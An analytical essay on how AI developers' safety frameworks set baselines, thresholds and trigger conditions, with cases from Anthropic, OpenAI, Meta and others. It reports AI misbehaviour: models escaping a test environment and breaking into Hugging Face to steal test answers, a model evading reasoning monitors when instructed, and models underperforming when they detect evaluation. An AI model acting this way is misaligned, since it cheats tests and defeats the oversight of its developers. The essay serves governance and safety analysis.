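| Internet only | 40% | 76% | 1.90 | Stronger safeguards |
| Internet and an older model | 55% | 76% | 1.38 | No change |

The new model is equally capable in both rows. The older model would also have passed when it was new, because 55% is only 1.38 times 40%. Neither model crosses the threshold when testers compare it with its predecessor, although the two together nearly double what people can do with the internet alone.

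The control groups in Anthropic's trials can use only the internet. Anthropic explains that it compares a model with "the most easily accessible alternative". The internet was a natural choice when few people used chatbots, but a free AI model may now be just as accessible as a search engine.

A trial of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Anthropic's system card, the report published with the model in February 2026, describes a test in which twenty molecular biologists with PhDs had up to 20 hours over three days to design new biological workflows. Those with the model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, but there was no significant difference between Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The uplift was therefore about 2 compared with the internet alone and about 1 compared with Opus 4.5. Anthropic had also decided to treat the result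 as a warning only if some participants succeeded fully, and none of the plans met that standard.

### Anthropic's biological trials

The best-documented trial tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The control group scored 25% on average, while people using Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, which is 2.53 times as high. Anthropic had judged that a ratio, or "uplift", of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that one of 5 or more would add significant risk.

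The result was below the 2.8 limit, but Anthropic decided it was too close to rule out the danger and applied stronger safeguards. The small groups justified that caution. Both averages had a margin of 13 percentage points. If those margins are standard deviations and each group had nine members, a rough 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from 1.8 to 3.6, which includes the limit.

No model could have reached the upper limit of 5, because the control group scored 25% and even a perfect score would have been an uplift of only 4. Anthropic gave an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, no model could have reached it either, because the largest possible gain was 75 points.

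In a separate series of trials, PhD-level experts were asked to write a protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus. Deloitte, a consultancy, designed the task and the marking scheme. Before testing Opus 4.5, Anthropic specified that either an uplift above 2 or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 would count as an important signal of growing capability. The control scores in the table are calculated by dividing each assisted score by the reported uplift.

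| | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 2 days | 4 days |
| Average score with the model | 50% | 67% |
| Control score implied | 27% | 34% |
| Uplift | 1.82 | 1.97 |
| Average critical failures | 8.4 | 5.8 |

People using Opus 4.5 scored about one percentage point below the uplift signal, which was 68%, or twice the control group's score. But they scored only 1.34 times as high as people using Opus 4, and some of that gain may have come from the two extra days. If the control group had used Opus 4, the result would therefore have fallen well short of the signal.

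Anthropic's account of the virus trials gives no group sizes, and Anterola and colleagues point out that the uplift figures come from small samples without confidence intervals. If the Opus 4.5 trial was as small and as noisy as the weapon-planning trial, the true uplift could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.6. In that case, the data couldn't show whether the uplift was above or below 2, or whether Opus 4.5 helped more than Opus 4.

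### Why a near miss doesn't show gaming

An honest trial can easily produce a result of 1.97 against a limit of 2, even though it looks suspicious. Anthropic set the limit in advance and published the result. The model also had 5.8 critical failures, so it didn't meet the other warning threshold of fewer than 4.5. Crossing either threshold would only have been a warning sign, so Anthropic had less reason to avoid it than if doing so had automatically triggered new safeguards.

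A developer that wanted a low uplift could strengthen the control group, for example by giving it more time. In its second trial, Anthropic doubled the time for both the control group and the group with the model, and the implied control score rose from 27% to 34%. Nobody outside the company can tell which group gained more from the extra time. Anthropic disclosed the change and compared each model with a control group that had worked under the same conditions.

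The next revision deserves more suspicion. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the critical-failure signal from 4.5 to 1.8, making the warning harder to trigger, and no longer mentioned the uplift signal. It explained that the lower figure better reflected the obstacles people would meet in a real laboratory. This is plausible, because a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol. Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures and would not have triggered the warning at the old figure either, so the change did not affect the outcome.

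A series of results bunched just below their limits would be better evidence of gaming, as would repeated changes to control groups that always lowered the uplift. Outsiders have too few trials to look for such patterns. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial at only one of seven companies, Anthropic. The six without a listed trial included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Judging companies by their near misses would therefore penalise Anthropic, which had published the most evidence.

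Trials can also understate what a model can do. Anterola and colleagues note that recent models increasingly recognise when testers are evaluating them, and a model that does so may perform worse. They suggest this, along with chance, as a possible explanation for the weaker results of Opus 4.6.

### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what other available models and tools already make possible. A developer that considers only marginal risk could release a dangerous model without extra safeguards if an equally dangerous one were already available.

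Version 1.1 of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* based its thresholds on whether AI would "uniquely enable" a route to catastrophe. The phrase can be read leniently, because a model can't uniquely enable something that a rival's model already enables. The Frontier Model Forum listed Meta among the companies that compared their models with currently available tools.

Meta has since changed the test. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), a company post from April, introduced Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. A model now reaches the "High" level if its release could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, even if other models could do the same. The framework still uses "uniquely enable" in one part of the "Critical" level, for risks that safeguards can't reduce.

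The new framework's baseline is also clearer and stricter. It covers only catastrophes that people couldn't cause with existing tools if they had no general-purpose AI, so a rival's release doesn't remove a danger from the list. Meta still tests comparable models from other companies, but does so to track progress and anticipate risks.

Anthropic's wording has been less consistent. In April 2026, the company said it measured the biological uplift of Claude Mythos Preview against the tools of 2023. That August, its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* described significant uplift as capabilities that a malicious actor "could not find anywhere else". Taken literally, that definition would excuse any model with an equally capable rival. But Anthropic wasn't using it to excuse Fable 5, because it had concluded that the model could provide such uplift.

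### OpenAI's clause on rivals

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework keeps the capability threshold fixed but allows the safeguards to change. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

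These conditions stop OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to match the least careful company's. But safeguards "stronger than the rival's" can still be weak if the rival has almost none, and OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk would rise. The public announcement is the easiest condition for outsiders to check. A clause like this can also influence other developers, because each company's safeguards may depend on those of its least careful competitor.

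### How total risk can rise in small steps

Suppose, using invented figures, that novices without AI succeed at a dangerous task 20% of the time. Companies then release a series of models without safeguards, and each raises the success rate to 1.25 times the rate with the best model already available. The rule again requires safeguards at an uplift of 1.5.

| Available to novices | Success rate | Uplift over the previous model | Uplift over no AI |
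|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20% | | |
| Model 1 | 25% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Model 2 | 31% | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| Model 3 | 39% | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| Model 4 | 49% | 1.25 | 2.44 |
| Model 5 | 61% | 1.25 | 3.05 |

If companies compare each model with the previous one, no model ever needs safeguards, even though the success rate triples. A fixed baseline would require safeguards from Model 2 onwards. Effective safeguards on Model 2 would also keep attackers from using its dangerous abilities, so the comparison point for Model 3 would stay lower.

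The five models could come from five companies, and each could truthfully call its own contribution small. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let the whole industry weaken its standards over time. This could happen even if no company intended it.

The Frontier Model Forum calls this a "shifting goalpost" and notes that fixing the baseline year can prevent it, but warns that a fixed year may become too inflexible. By 2030, a small and outdated model might still help novices much more than the tools of 2021 did, even if nobody would choose it over the alternatives. More and more models would cross the threshold, so crossing it would no longer distinguish a new danger from an old one. A fixed baseline is also hard to test, because participants can't forget what they have learned from AI since 2021.

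Anthropic had a version of this problem with its upper biological threshold, which covers novel weapons. In April 2026 it acknowledged that, if the threshold was read literally, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help" to skilled teams, and it planned to revise the wording. By September, it had changed the comparison from tools to people, so a model now crosses the threshold if it can replace the world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

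Anthropic examined a harmless version of that question with Claude Mythos 5.1. Five teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using AI, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. The two teams with plant disease specialists did slightly better overall, but the best generalist team beat one of them on every measure. Because all five teams used AI, the exercise could show that specialists added little to an AI-assisted team, but not how such a team compares with specialists working without AI. Anthropic concluded from its wider testing that the model did not cross the threshold, citing its weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement.

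### When a safeguard changes little

The best argument for considering rivals is that a safeguard prevents little harm if attackers can easily use another model. In a hypothetical example, two companies offer equally capable models but only one has safeguards, so most attackers switch to the other.

| Companies with safeguards | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|
| Neither | 100 |
| One | 90 |
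| Both | 10 |

A company that adds safeguards alone prevents only 10 attacks, and might reasonably decide that this doesn't justify the cost and the inconvenience to legitimate users. But if its rival already has safeguards, adding its own prevents 80. If each company assumes the other won't add safeguards, and so adds none itself, there will be 100 attacks instead of the 10 there would be if both had them.

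Developers recognise the problem. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of safety as "a collective action problem" and Google DeepMind's statement that its measures will protect society effectively only if other relevant organisations offer similar protection. This is a good argument for common rules, but it can also give each company a reason to wait for the others.

The argument for relaxing safeguards is strongest when the rival model is freely downloadable, because nobody can recall the copies. It is weaker when the rival offers its model only through its own servers, since that company could add safeguards at any time. The argument also depends on the two models being equally useful for causing the specific harm, which similar scores on a general benchmark don't establish. Some attackers may not switch to the rival model, because they don't know about it or lack the skill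 to run it.

### Baselines for the speed of AI research

For AI that automates AI research, the baseline is a speed. Anterola and colleagues compare the wording of three companies' frameworks.

| Company | Compared with | Speed that crosses the threshold | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | Five times as fast | Several months |
| Anthropic, until early 2026 | 2018 to 2024 | Twice as fast | One year |
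| Anthropic, April 2026 | The pace expected without significant help from AI | Twice as fast | One year |
| Google DeepMind | "Historical rates" | "Substantially" faster | Not stated |

Anthropic's doubling of the rate of progress would fit two years of gains into one. In its example, computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice that rate, the gain in one year would be 81-fold.

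The choice of years can matter as much as the multiple. Suppose, for illustration, that a capability index rose by an average of 10 points a year from 2018 to 2024, but by 15 points in 2024 alone. Doubling the longer-term average requires 20 points a year, only a third more than the 2024 pace. OpenAI's threshold, five times the 2024 pace, requires 75. If progress was already accelerating, a later baseline sets a higher threshold for the same multiple.

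Anthropic's newer baseline is harder to check because nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without AI. A bond issuer's business-as-usual baseline has the same weakness. But the newer baseline is more relevant because it concerns whether AI itself caused the acceleration.

Meta's current framework includes a scenario for losing control of AI in which development accelerates until new capabilities appear faster than the company can evaluate them. Unlike a historical rate, this baseline reflects whether the company can keep up. But a company with slow evaluations would reach the limit sooner, and one with quick but superficial evaluations might never notice that it had reached it.

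### A test based on the trend

Anterola and colleagues propose a procedure that outsiders could carry out. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and calculate the normal pace, r₀, from a fixed period. They then divide a new model's gain over an earlier model from the same company by the time between the two releases. The model crosses the threshold if

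(C₂ − C₁) ÷ (t₂ − t₁) ≥ 5 × r₀

where C₁ and C₂ are the two models' scores and t₁ and t₂ their release dates, at least three months apart.

The factor of five comes from OpenAI's wording. Anterola and colleagues argue that it is compatible with Anthropic's doubling because both imply the same amount of extra progress. Twice the normal pace for a year produces 24 months of progress, 12 more than usual. Five times the normal pace for three months produces 15 months of progress, also 12 more than usual. This assumes that "several months" means three and that both companies start from the same normal pace, which is doubtful because they use different reference periods.

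The reference period must stay fixed. If the pace rises by 50% every year, it will be about five times the original pace after four years, but a company that kept updating its baseline to the previous year would only ever see a 50% increase.

Anterola and colleagues applied the procedure to Mythos Preview, using scores they read from a chart in Anthropic's system card. For the normal pace, they used the gain from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 16 points in 357 days, or 16.4 points a year. The table compares Mythos Preview's progress with three baselines. The last row applies the same arithmetic to a moving baseline, which they advise against.

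| Gain measured from | Points a year | Baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, 134 days earlier | 43.6 | Normal pace, 16.4 points a year | 2.7 |
| Opus 4.6, 61 days earlier | 53.9 | Normal pace, 16.4 points a year | 3.3 |
| Opus 4.6, 61 days earlier | 53.9 | Pace from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, 35 points a year | 1.5 |

Mythos Preview did not cross the proposed threshold by any of these measures. It would have crossed it only if the normal pace were below 8.7 points a year. Progress since Opus 4.5 was more than twice the normal pace, but it had lasted only 134 days and produced about seven extra months of progress, less than the 12 that both companies' thresholds imply.

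The calculation is rough. The normal pace is based on just two models, and Anthropic built its version of the index from a different set of benchmarks than Epoch did. A company could also delay a release to make its progress look slower. The test is also backward-looking, because the gain from one model to the next happened before the newer model could help with research. Anterola and colleagues see this as a reason every company should be able to accept the threshold as a minimum, but it also means the warning could come late.

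The speed of progress doesn't show what caused it. Anthropic agreed that Mythos Preview's gains were above the previous trend, but attributed them to factors other than AI-accelerated research and concluded that the model did not cross the company's threshold. In September 2026 it reported that it had seen no sustained doubling due to AI. To check such a judgement, outsiders would need to know how much computing power and staff the company had added. Anterola and colleagues suggest that a sharp acceleration might justify stronger safeguards whatever caused it, since there would be less time to adapt defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons.

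## Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

A threshold has no effect until someone concludes that a model has crossed it. Anthropic saw faster progress in Mythos Preview but judged that AI had not caused the speedup, so it concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research. The rules for reaching such a conclusion, called the trigger condition, can make the same threshold strict or lenient.

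| Part of the trigger condition | Stricter version | More lenient version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of proof | Act unless tests rule out a crossing | Act only when tests have shown a crossing |
| Test | A version that doesn't refuse, with many attempts | The released version, with few attempts |
| Timing | During development and after each upgrade | Once, shortly before release |
| Several conditions | Any one is enough | All must hold together |
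| Decision | Someone with no stake in the release | An executive who wants to release the model |

### How much proof a crossing needs

Whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold depended on the standard of proof. Its uplift in the weapon-planning trial was 2.53, below Anthropic's limit of 2.8, but the rough 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 3.6 extended above that limit.

| Standard | What the trial must show | Verdict on Opus 4 |
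|---|---|---|
| Shown | The whole interval is above 2.8 | Not crossed |
| Likely | The best estimate is above 2.8 | Not crossed |
| Cannot be ruled out | Part of the interval is above 2.8 | Treated as crossed |

Anthropic applied stronger safeguards, which only the last of these standards would have required. A small trial gives a wide interval, which makes it harder both to prove a crossing and to rule one out. Weak evidence therefore helps a developer that acts only on a proven crossing and hurts one that has to rule a crossing out. With the same average scores, Anthropic would have needed more than 100 people in each group, rather than the roughly nine it had, to bring the top of the interval below 2.8.

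The right standard depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Suppose p is the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, k is the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and L is the loss if the developer misses a real crossing. Adding safeguards is the better choice when

p × L > (1 − p) × k

If k is $200 million and L is $3.8 billion (both invented figures), safeguards are worth adding once p exceeds 5%. But if only $200 million of the loss would fall on the developer, it is financially better off waiting until p exceeds 50%. A developer that ignores losses to others will therefore demand more proof than society would want.

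In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind acted on the stricter standard for biological weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), they strengthened their safeguards because tests could not rule out that new models might help people create such weapons. The companies reported tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. OpenAI first took these steps for ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and has since applied similar safeguards to the GPT-5 models.

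A careful developer that is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold would apply the safeguards as a precaution. Doing so is also convenient, because the company need not specify what result would have proved a crossing. Once it has built the safeguards, it can often reuse them for the next model at little extra cost.

Developers don't apply the strict "cannot be ruled out" standard everywhere. In a test of influence campaigns, a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 trained not to refuse scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Those criticisms are reasonable, but under the strict standard, an inconclusive result is a reason to act.

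### Which tests count, and when

OpenAI extended the precautionary standard to cyberattacks in February 2026, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" for cyber risk. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests, all of which a model had to pass before OpenAI would consider that rating.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
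| Professional-level hacking puzzles | About the same | About the same |
| Finding and exploiting real flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Attacks on simulated networks | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

OpenAI had not rated GPT-5.2-Codex High, because the model was not consistent enough. The company measured consistency with the web application test, on which the two models differed by about one challenge out of 34. If that result decided the earlier rating, this very small difference determined whether a model needed the safeguards.

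Even passing all three tests did not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the threshold, because the threshold concerns attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" and the simulated networks were easier to attack. The model also solved none of the longer, more realistic attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it. A developer that required proof could have used these results to withhold the High rating, but OpenAI applied the rating because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

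A developer must also decide when a model needs new tests. In its framework, Google promises them when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the watchdog group the Midas Project, Google first replied that its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later added that it had run further safety tests. A developer can avoid a new evaluation, at least for a while, by classifying a much stronger system as a version of an old one.

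### The final decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases the decision on "holistic judgment" as well as test scores. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then makes the final decision, and can do so without the group. The same leadership appoints the group's members. The board can reverse a decision, but its members also serve the company that wants to release the model.

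Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. His account is still useful evidence that the incentive predicted by theory exists, because he has inside knowledge.

Many bond contracts, including General Mills's, remove some of this discretion by treating a target as missed if the issuer reports nothing. But if an AI developer announces nothing, it appears to outsiders not to have crossed its threshold. The "cannot be ruled out" standard is closer to the bond rule because it requires the developer to show that it has not crossed the threshold, but the developer still decides whether its evidence is sufficient.

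### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The High rating led to a dispute over which safeguards it required. Some safeguards protect against people who misuse a model, and others against misalignment, in which the model itself acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required misalignment safeguards.

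In OpenAI's table of cyber thresholds, the safeguards for a High model include protection "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The neighbouring column describes the risk that a model able to bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine the company's oversight "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". This capability is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

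| | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers misalignment safeguards | High cyber capability | High cyber capability and long-range autonomy |
| Main support in the text | The column of safeguards | The column explaining the risk |
| Result for GPT-5.3-Codex | Safeguards required | Safeguards not required |

The Midas Project's reading is more natural, because companies usually state the conditions of a duty where they state the duty. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had read the clause the same way in April 2025, with the qualifier "probably". An appendix to the framework also lists a lack of autonomy as one way to show that misalignment safeguards are sufficient. If the duty applied only to autonomous models, no model could satisfy it by lacking autonomy.

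OpenAI's reading has some support too. The risk column gives the reason for the safeguards, and a model that can't act alone for long poses less of that risk. Elsewhere, the framework lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a response to long-range autonomy in models with High capabilities. OpenAI acknowledged that its wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify what it meant. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that it didn't look ambiguous to him.

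The two readings also place the burden of proof differently. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI had to show that the model lacked autonomy or provide other safeguards. Under OpenAI's reading, the safeguards applied only if the model had autonomy, and OpenAI concluded from indirect tests and its experts' judgement that it didn't. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy, so it applied a strict standard of proof to one half of the condition and a lenient one to the other. If it had also asked whether it could rule out autonomy, it might have needed the safeguards even under its own reading.

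The disagreement had practical consequences. OpenAI monitored internal use of the model, but staff reviewed the results only afterwards, and the company acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal risks. OpenAI published its interpretation on the same day as it released the model that benefited from it, which looks bad. But the company had volunteered the High rating that started the dispute, even though it had evidence it could have used to avoid that rating.

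Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the Midas Project alleged a legal violation as well as a broken promise. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### OpenAI's first "Critical" rating

OpenAI's duty is much heavier at the "Critical" level. For cyberattacks, the company promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards for that level. A model can meet this part of the trigger by either exploiting unknown flaws or devising new kinds of attack, which makes it easier to meet than if both were required.

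A dispute over the Critical level began before OpenAI used it. In July 2026, two OpenAI models got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a hacking test they were taking. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and the other was a more capable unreleased model. Nolan (2026) reported that several experts believed the models had crossed the Critical threshold.

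Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, agreed but thought the point was arguable. One part of the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", and the attack may not have involved the most severe kind. The other part has no such requirement, but OpenAI could dispute whether the target was "hardened" or the strategy "novel". The company did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) confirmed that the company had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High.

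The breach also showed that a developer has to guess how capable a model is when choosing precautions for testing it. Monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A trigger that applies only when a developer is about to release a model publicly would miss this danger, which arises during testing.

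OpenAI gave its first Critical rating to a different model, Astra, which had no part in the breach.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating and paused Astra work that did not meet new security rules |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
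| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

By September, OpenAI had strong evidence for the rating. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. The model also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

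It is less clear whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. In February, it had treated a model as High because it could not rule out that the model had crossed that threshold. If the same standard applied to Critical, the duty to halt began on 7 August. OpenAI paused only some of its work on Astra, but it could argue that it had specified stricter controls by then, which would have ended the duty. If the duty instead began with the formal rating on 1 September, the promise required no halt, because OpenAI had already judged its safeguards sufficient.

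The promise is weak under either interpretation, because the halt ends once OpenAI specifies a standard of its own choosing. Its 2025 framework described safeguards for the High level but none for Critical. The framework included a plan to update it before any model reached Critical, and OpenAI was rewriting it by August 2026.

Astra did trigger the internal safeguards that were at issue in February. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives both the model's cyber capabilities and its ability to act autonomously as the reason, which is consistent with OpenAI's reading of the clause. But the models in the Hugging Face breach had reportedly worked on their own for days, and Johnston asked why the safeguards had not applied to them.

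### Anthropic's crossing by expectation

In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November 2026 as part of the paperwork for selling its shares to the public, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Yet in a system card dated one day earlier, the company had concluded that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

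Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* how both statements can be true. Under Anthropic's policy, either of two conditions meets the threshold. The first is that a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to that. The second is that Anthropic can "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The filing relied on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", which a judgement about one existing model can't contradict.

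Suppose, using invented figures, that AI has already raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times the normal rate and Anthropic forecasts 2.3 times for the coming year. The threshold would be crossed if the trigger were based on expected progress but not if it were based on observed progress, even though the current model is the same in both cases.

The route based on pace also requires several conditions to hold together. The pace of progress must double, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress. Doubling researchers' productivity may not double the pace of progress. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, explains that researchers could become about four times as productive without doubling the pace, because extra work brings diminishing returns.

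The April verdict on Mythos Preview depended on the condition about causes. According to *Overview*, from the same set of notes, Anthropic measured an acceleration of 1.86 to 4.3 times, depending on the date from which it measured the change. Most of that range is above 2. In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold by either route.

The evidence put Anthropic closer to the threshold than its public statements suggested. In August, the company said the acceleration was less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

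A trigger is stricter when a company acts on expectations, because benchmark scores show a faster pace of research only after the research has happened. In the filing, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test result. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it withheld some forecasts to avoid helping competitors.

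Where Anthropic announced the crossing may also matter. It did so in its share prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors can sue a company for leaving a serious known risk out of its prospectus, so Anthropic had a legal reason to disclose the crossing there. It may also have had a commercial reason, since some investors would welcome evidence that its AI speeds up research.

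The immediate consequences were modest. Anthropic wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. Its policy sets out plans for this level, including keeping records of all critical development work, using AI systems to look for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and doing research on security and alignment. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following them on its own.

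At least one of the plans was already largely complete. Anthropic wanted its own search for ways around its safeguards to outperform all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such workarounds. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic achieved this for biological weapons safeguards on 6 October, five weeks before it disclosed the crossing. When Anthropic set the goal in February, it had only "moderate confidence" of success, so the work may have been hard, even if doing it early made the duty look easy by the time it applied.

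At the end of November, Anthropic announced a larger restriction. It had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive's essay announcing the pause, described the company's actions as voluntary. The pause shows that Anthropic was willing to hold back its products, but it is not evidence that the threshold required this.

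### How demanding the duties were

These crossings are strong evidence against the claim that developers set thresholds their models will never reach. OpenAI published its current cyber thresholds in April 2025. It treated a model as High ten months later and rated one Critical within 17 months. The crossings do not show whether reaching a threshold forced a developer to do much that it would not have done anyway.

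OpenAI announced the High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex on the day of release, with safeguards against misuse in place. This timing is consistent with either gaming the threshold or preparing early. In November 2025, OpenAI had predicted that its models would cross the threshold "in the near future", and it spent months building the safeguards. Testers then spent 1,375 hours trying to defeat one of them and found six methods that worked on every harmful request in the trial. OpenAI decided that these did not need to delay the release, partly because it had other layers of protection. OpenAI therefore has as much room for judgement in deciding whether safeguards are sufficient as in deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold.

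Astra's safeguards were more expensive. New monitoring added about 20% to computing costs where it applied, according to Constantin. OpenAI also restricted access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. When tested with attempts to trick it into giving cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI found that Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. The company released Astra 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical.

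The threshold may not have caused all of these burdens. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face breach, and it might have introduced much of the monitoring for the same reason.

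## How frameworks and safety goals change over time

An AI developer can rewrite its framework while a model is approaching a threshold. Developers who are gaming their frameworks would mostly loosen rules shortly before a model crosses a threshold, while those who are learning would tighten some rules and loosen others, based on evidence. The table lists the main revisions since 2025.

| Revision | Earlier rule | New rule | Direction | How near the company was |
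|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release above "medium" risk | Release of "High" models with sufficient safeguards | Mixed | Three months before it first treated a model as High |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard covers theft by employees | Excludes employees with access to systems that handle model weights | Looser | Eight days before it first applied the standard |
| xAI, August 2025 | Draft with specific capability thresholds | Limits on dishonesty and filter failures | Looser | Grok 4 exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds |
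| Anthropic, February 2026 | Make its own models acceptably safe whatever rivals do | Its own plans, plus recommendations for the industry | Mixed | Already applying its first biological safeguards |
| Meta, April 2026 | Model must "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | Model could "substantially contribute" to one | Stricter | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Fewer thresholds, lower security level | Earlier thresholds, higher security level | Stricter | Could not rule out biological danger in 2025 |
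| xAI, June 2026 | Dishonesty below 50% | Overall judgement of more types of risk | Mixed | Some models had exceeded the limit |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Safeguards during development only for "Critical" models | Monitoring of training for less capable models too | Stricter | Astra possibly Critical |

Developers loosened some rules and tightened others when a model was close to a threshold, so the timing of a change doesn't by itself show that a developer was gaming the rules. But the two revisions that only loosened a rule each removed a requirement that was about to apply or that a model had already exceeded.

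### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, barred the release of any model whose risk was above "medium" after safeguards. A model with dangerous abilities could therefore already be released if its safeguards worked well enough. Under the new version, OpenAI rates the abilities first and then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This change is smaller than it sounds in Fortune's (2025) report that OpenAI had given up its promise not to release any model above "medium" risk. However, OpenAI no longer grades the remaining risk, so outsiders have one less judgement to check.

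OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, the danger that models could change people's beliefs on a large scale. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm to be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The company now handles persuasion through its usage rules, which include limits on political campaigning, and its investigations of influence operations.

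Harmful manipulation returned a year later in a companion document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026). The framework has risk tiers for manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The European Union's code of practice names the same four risks, so OpenAI may have brought manipulation back because of regulation, without any new evidence about the danger.

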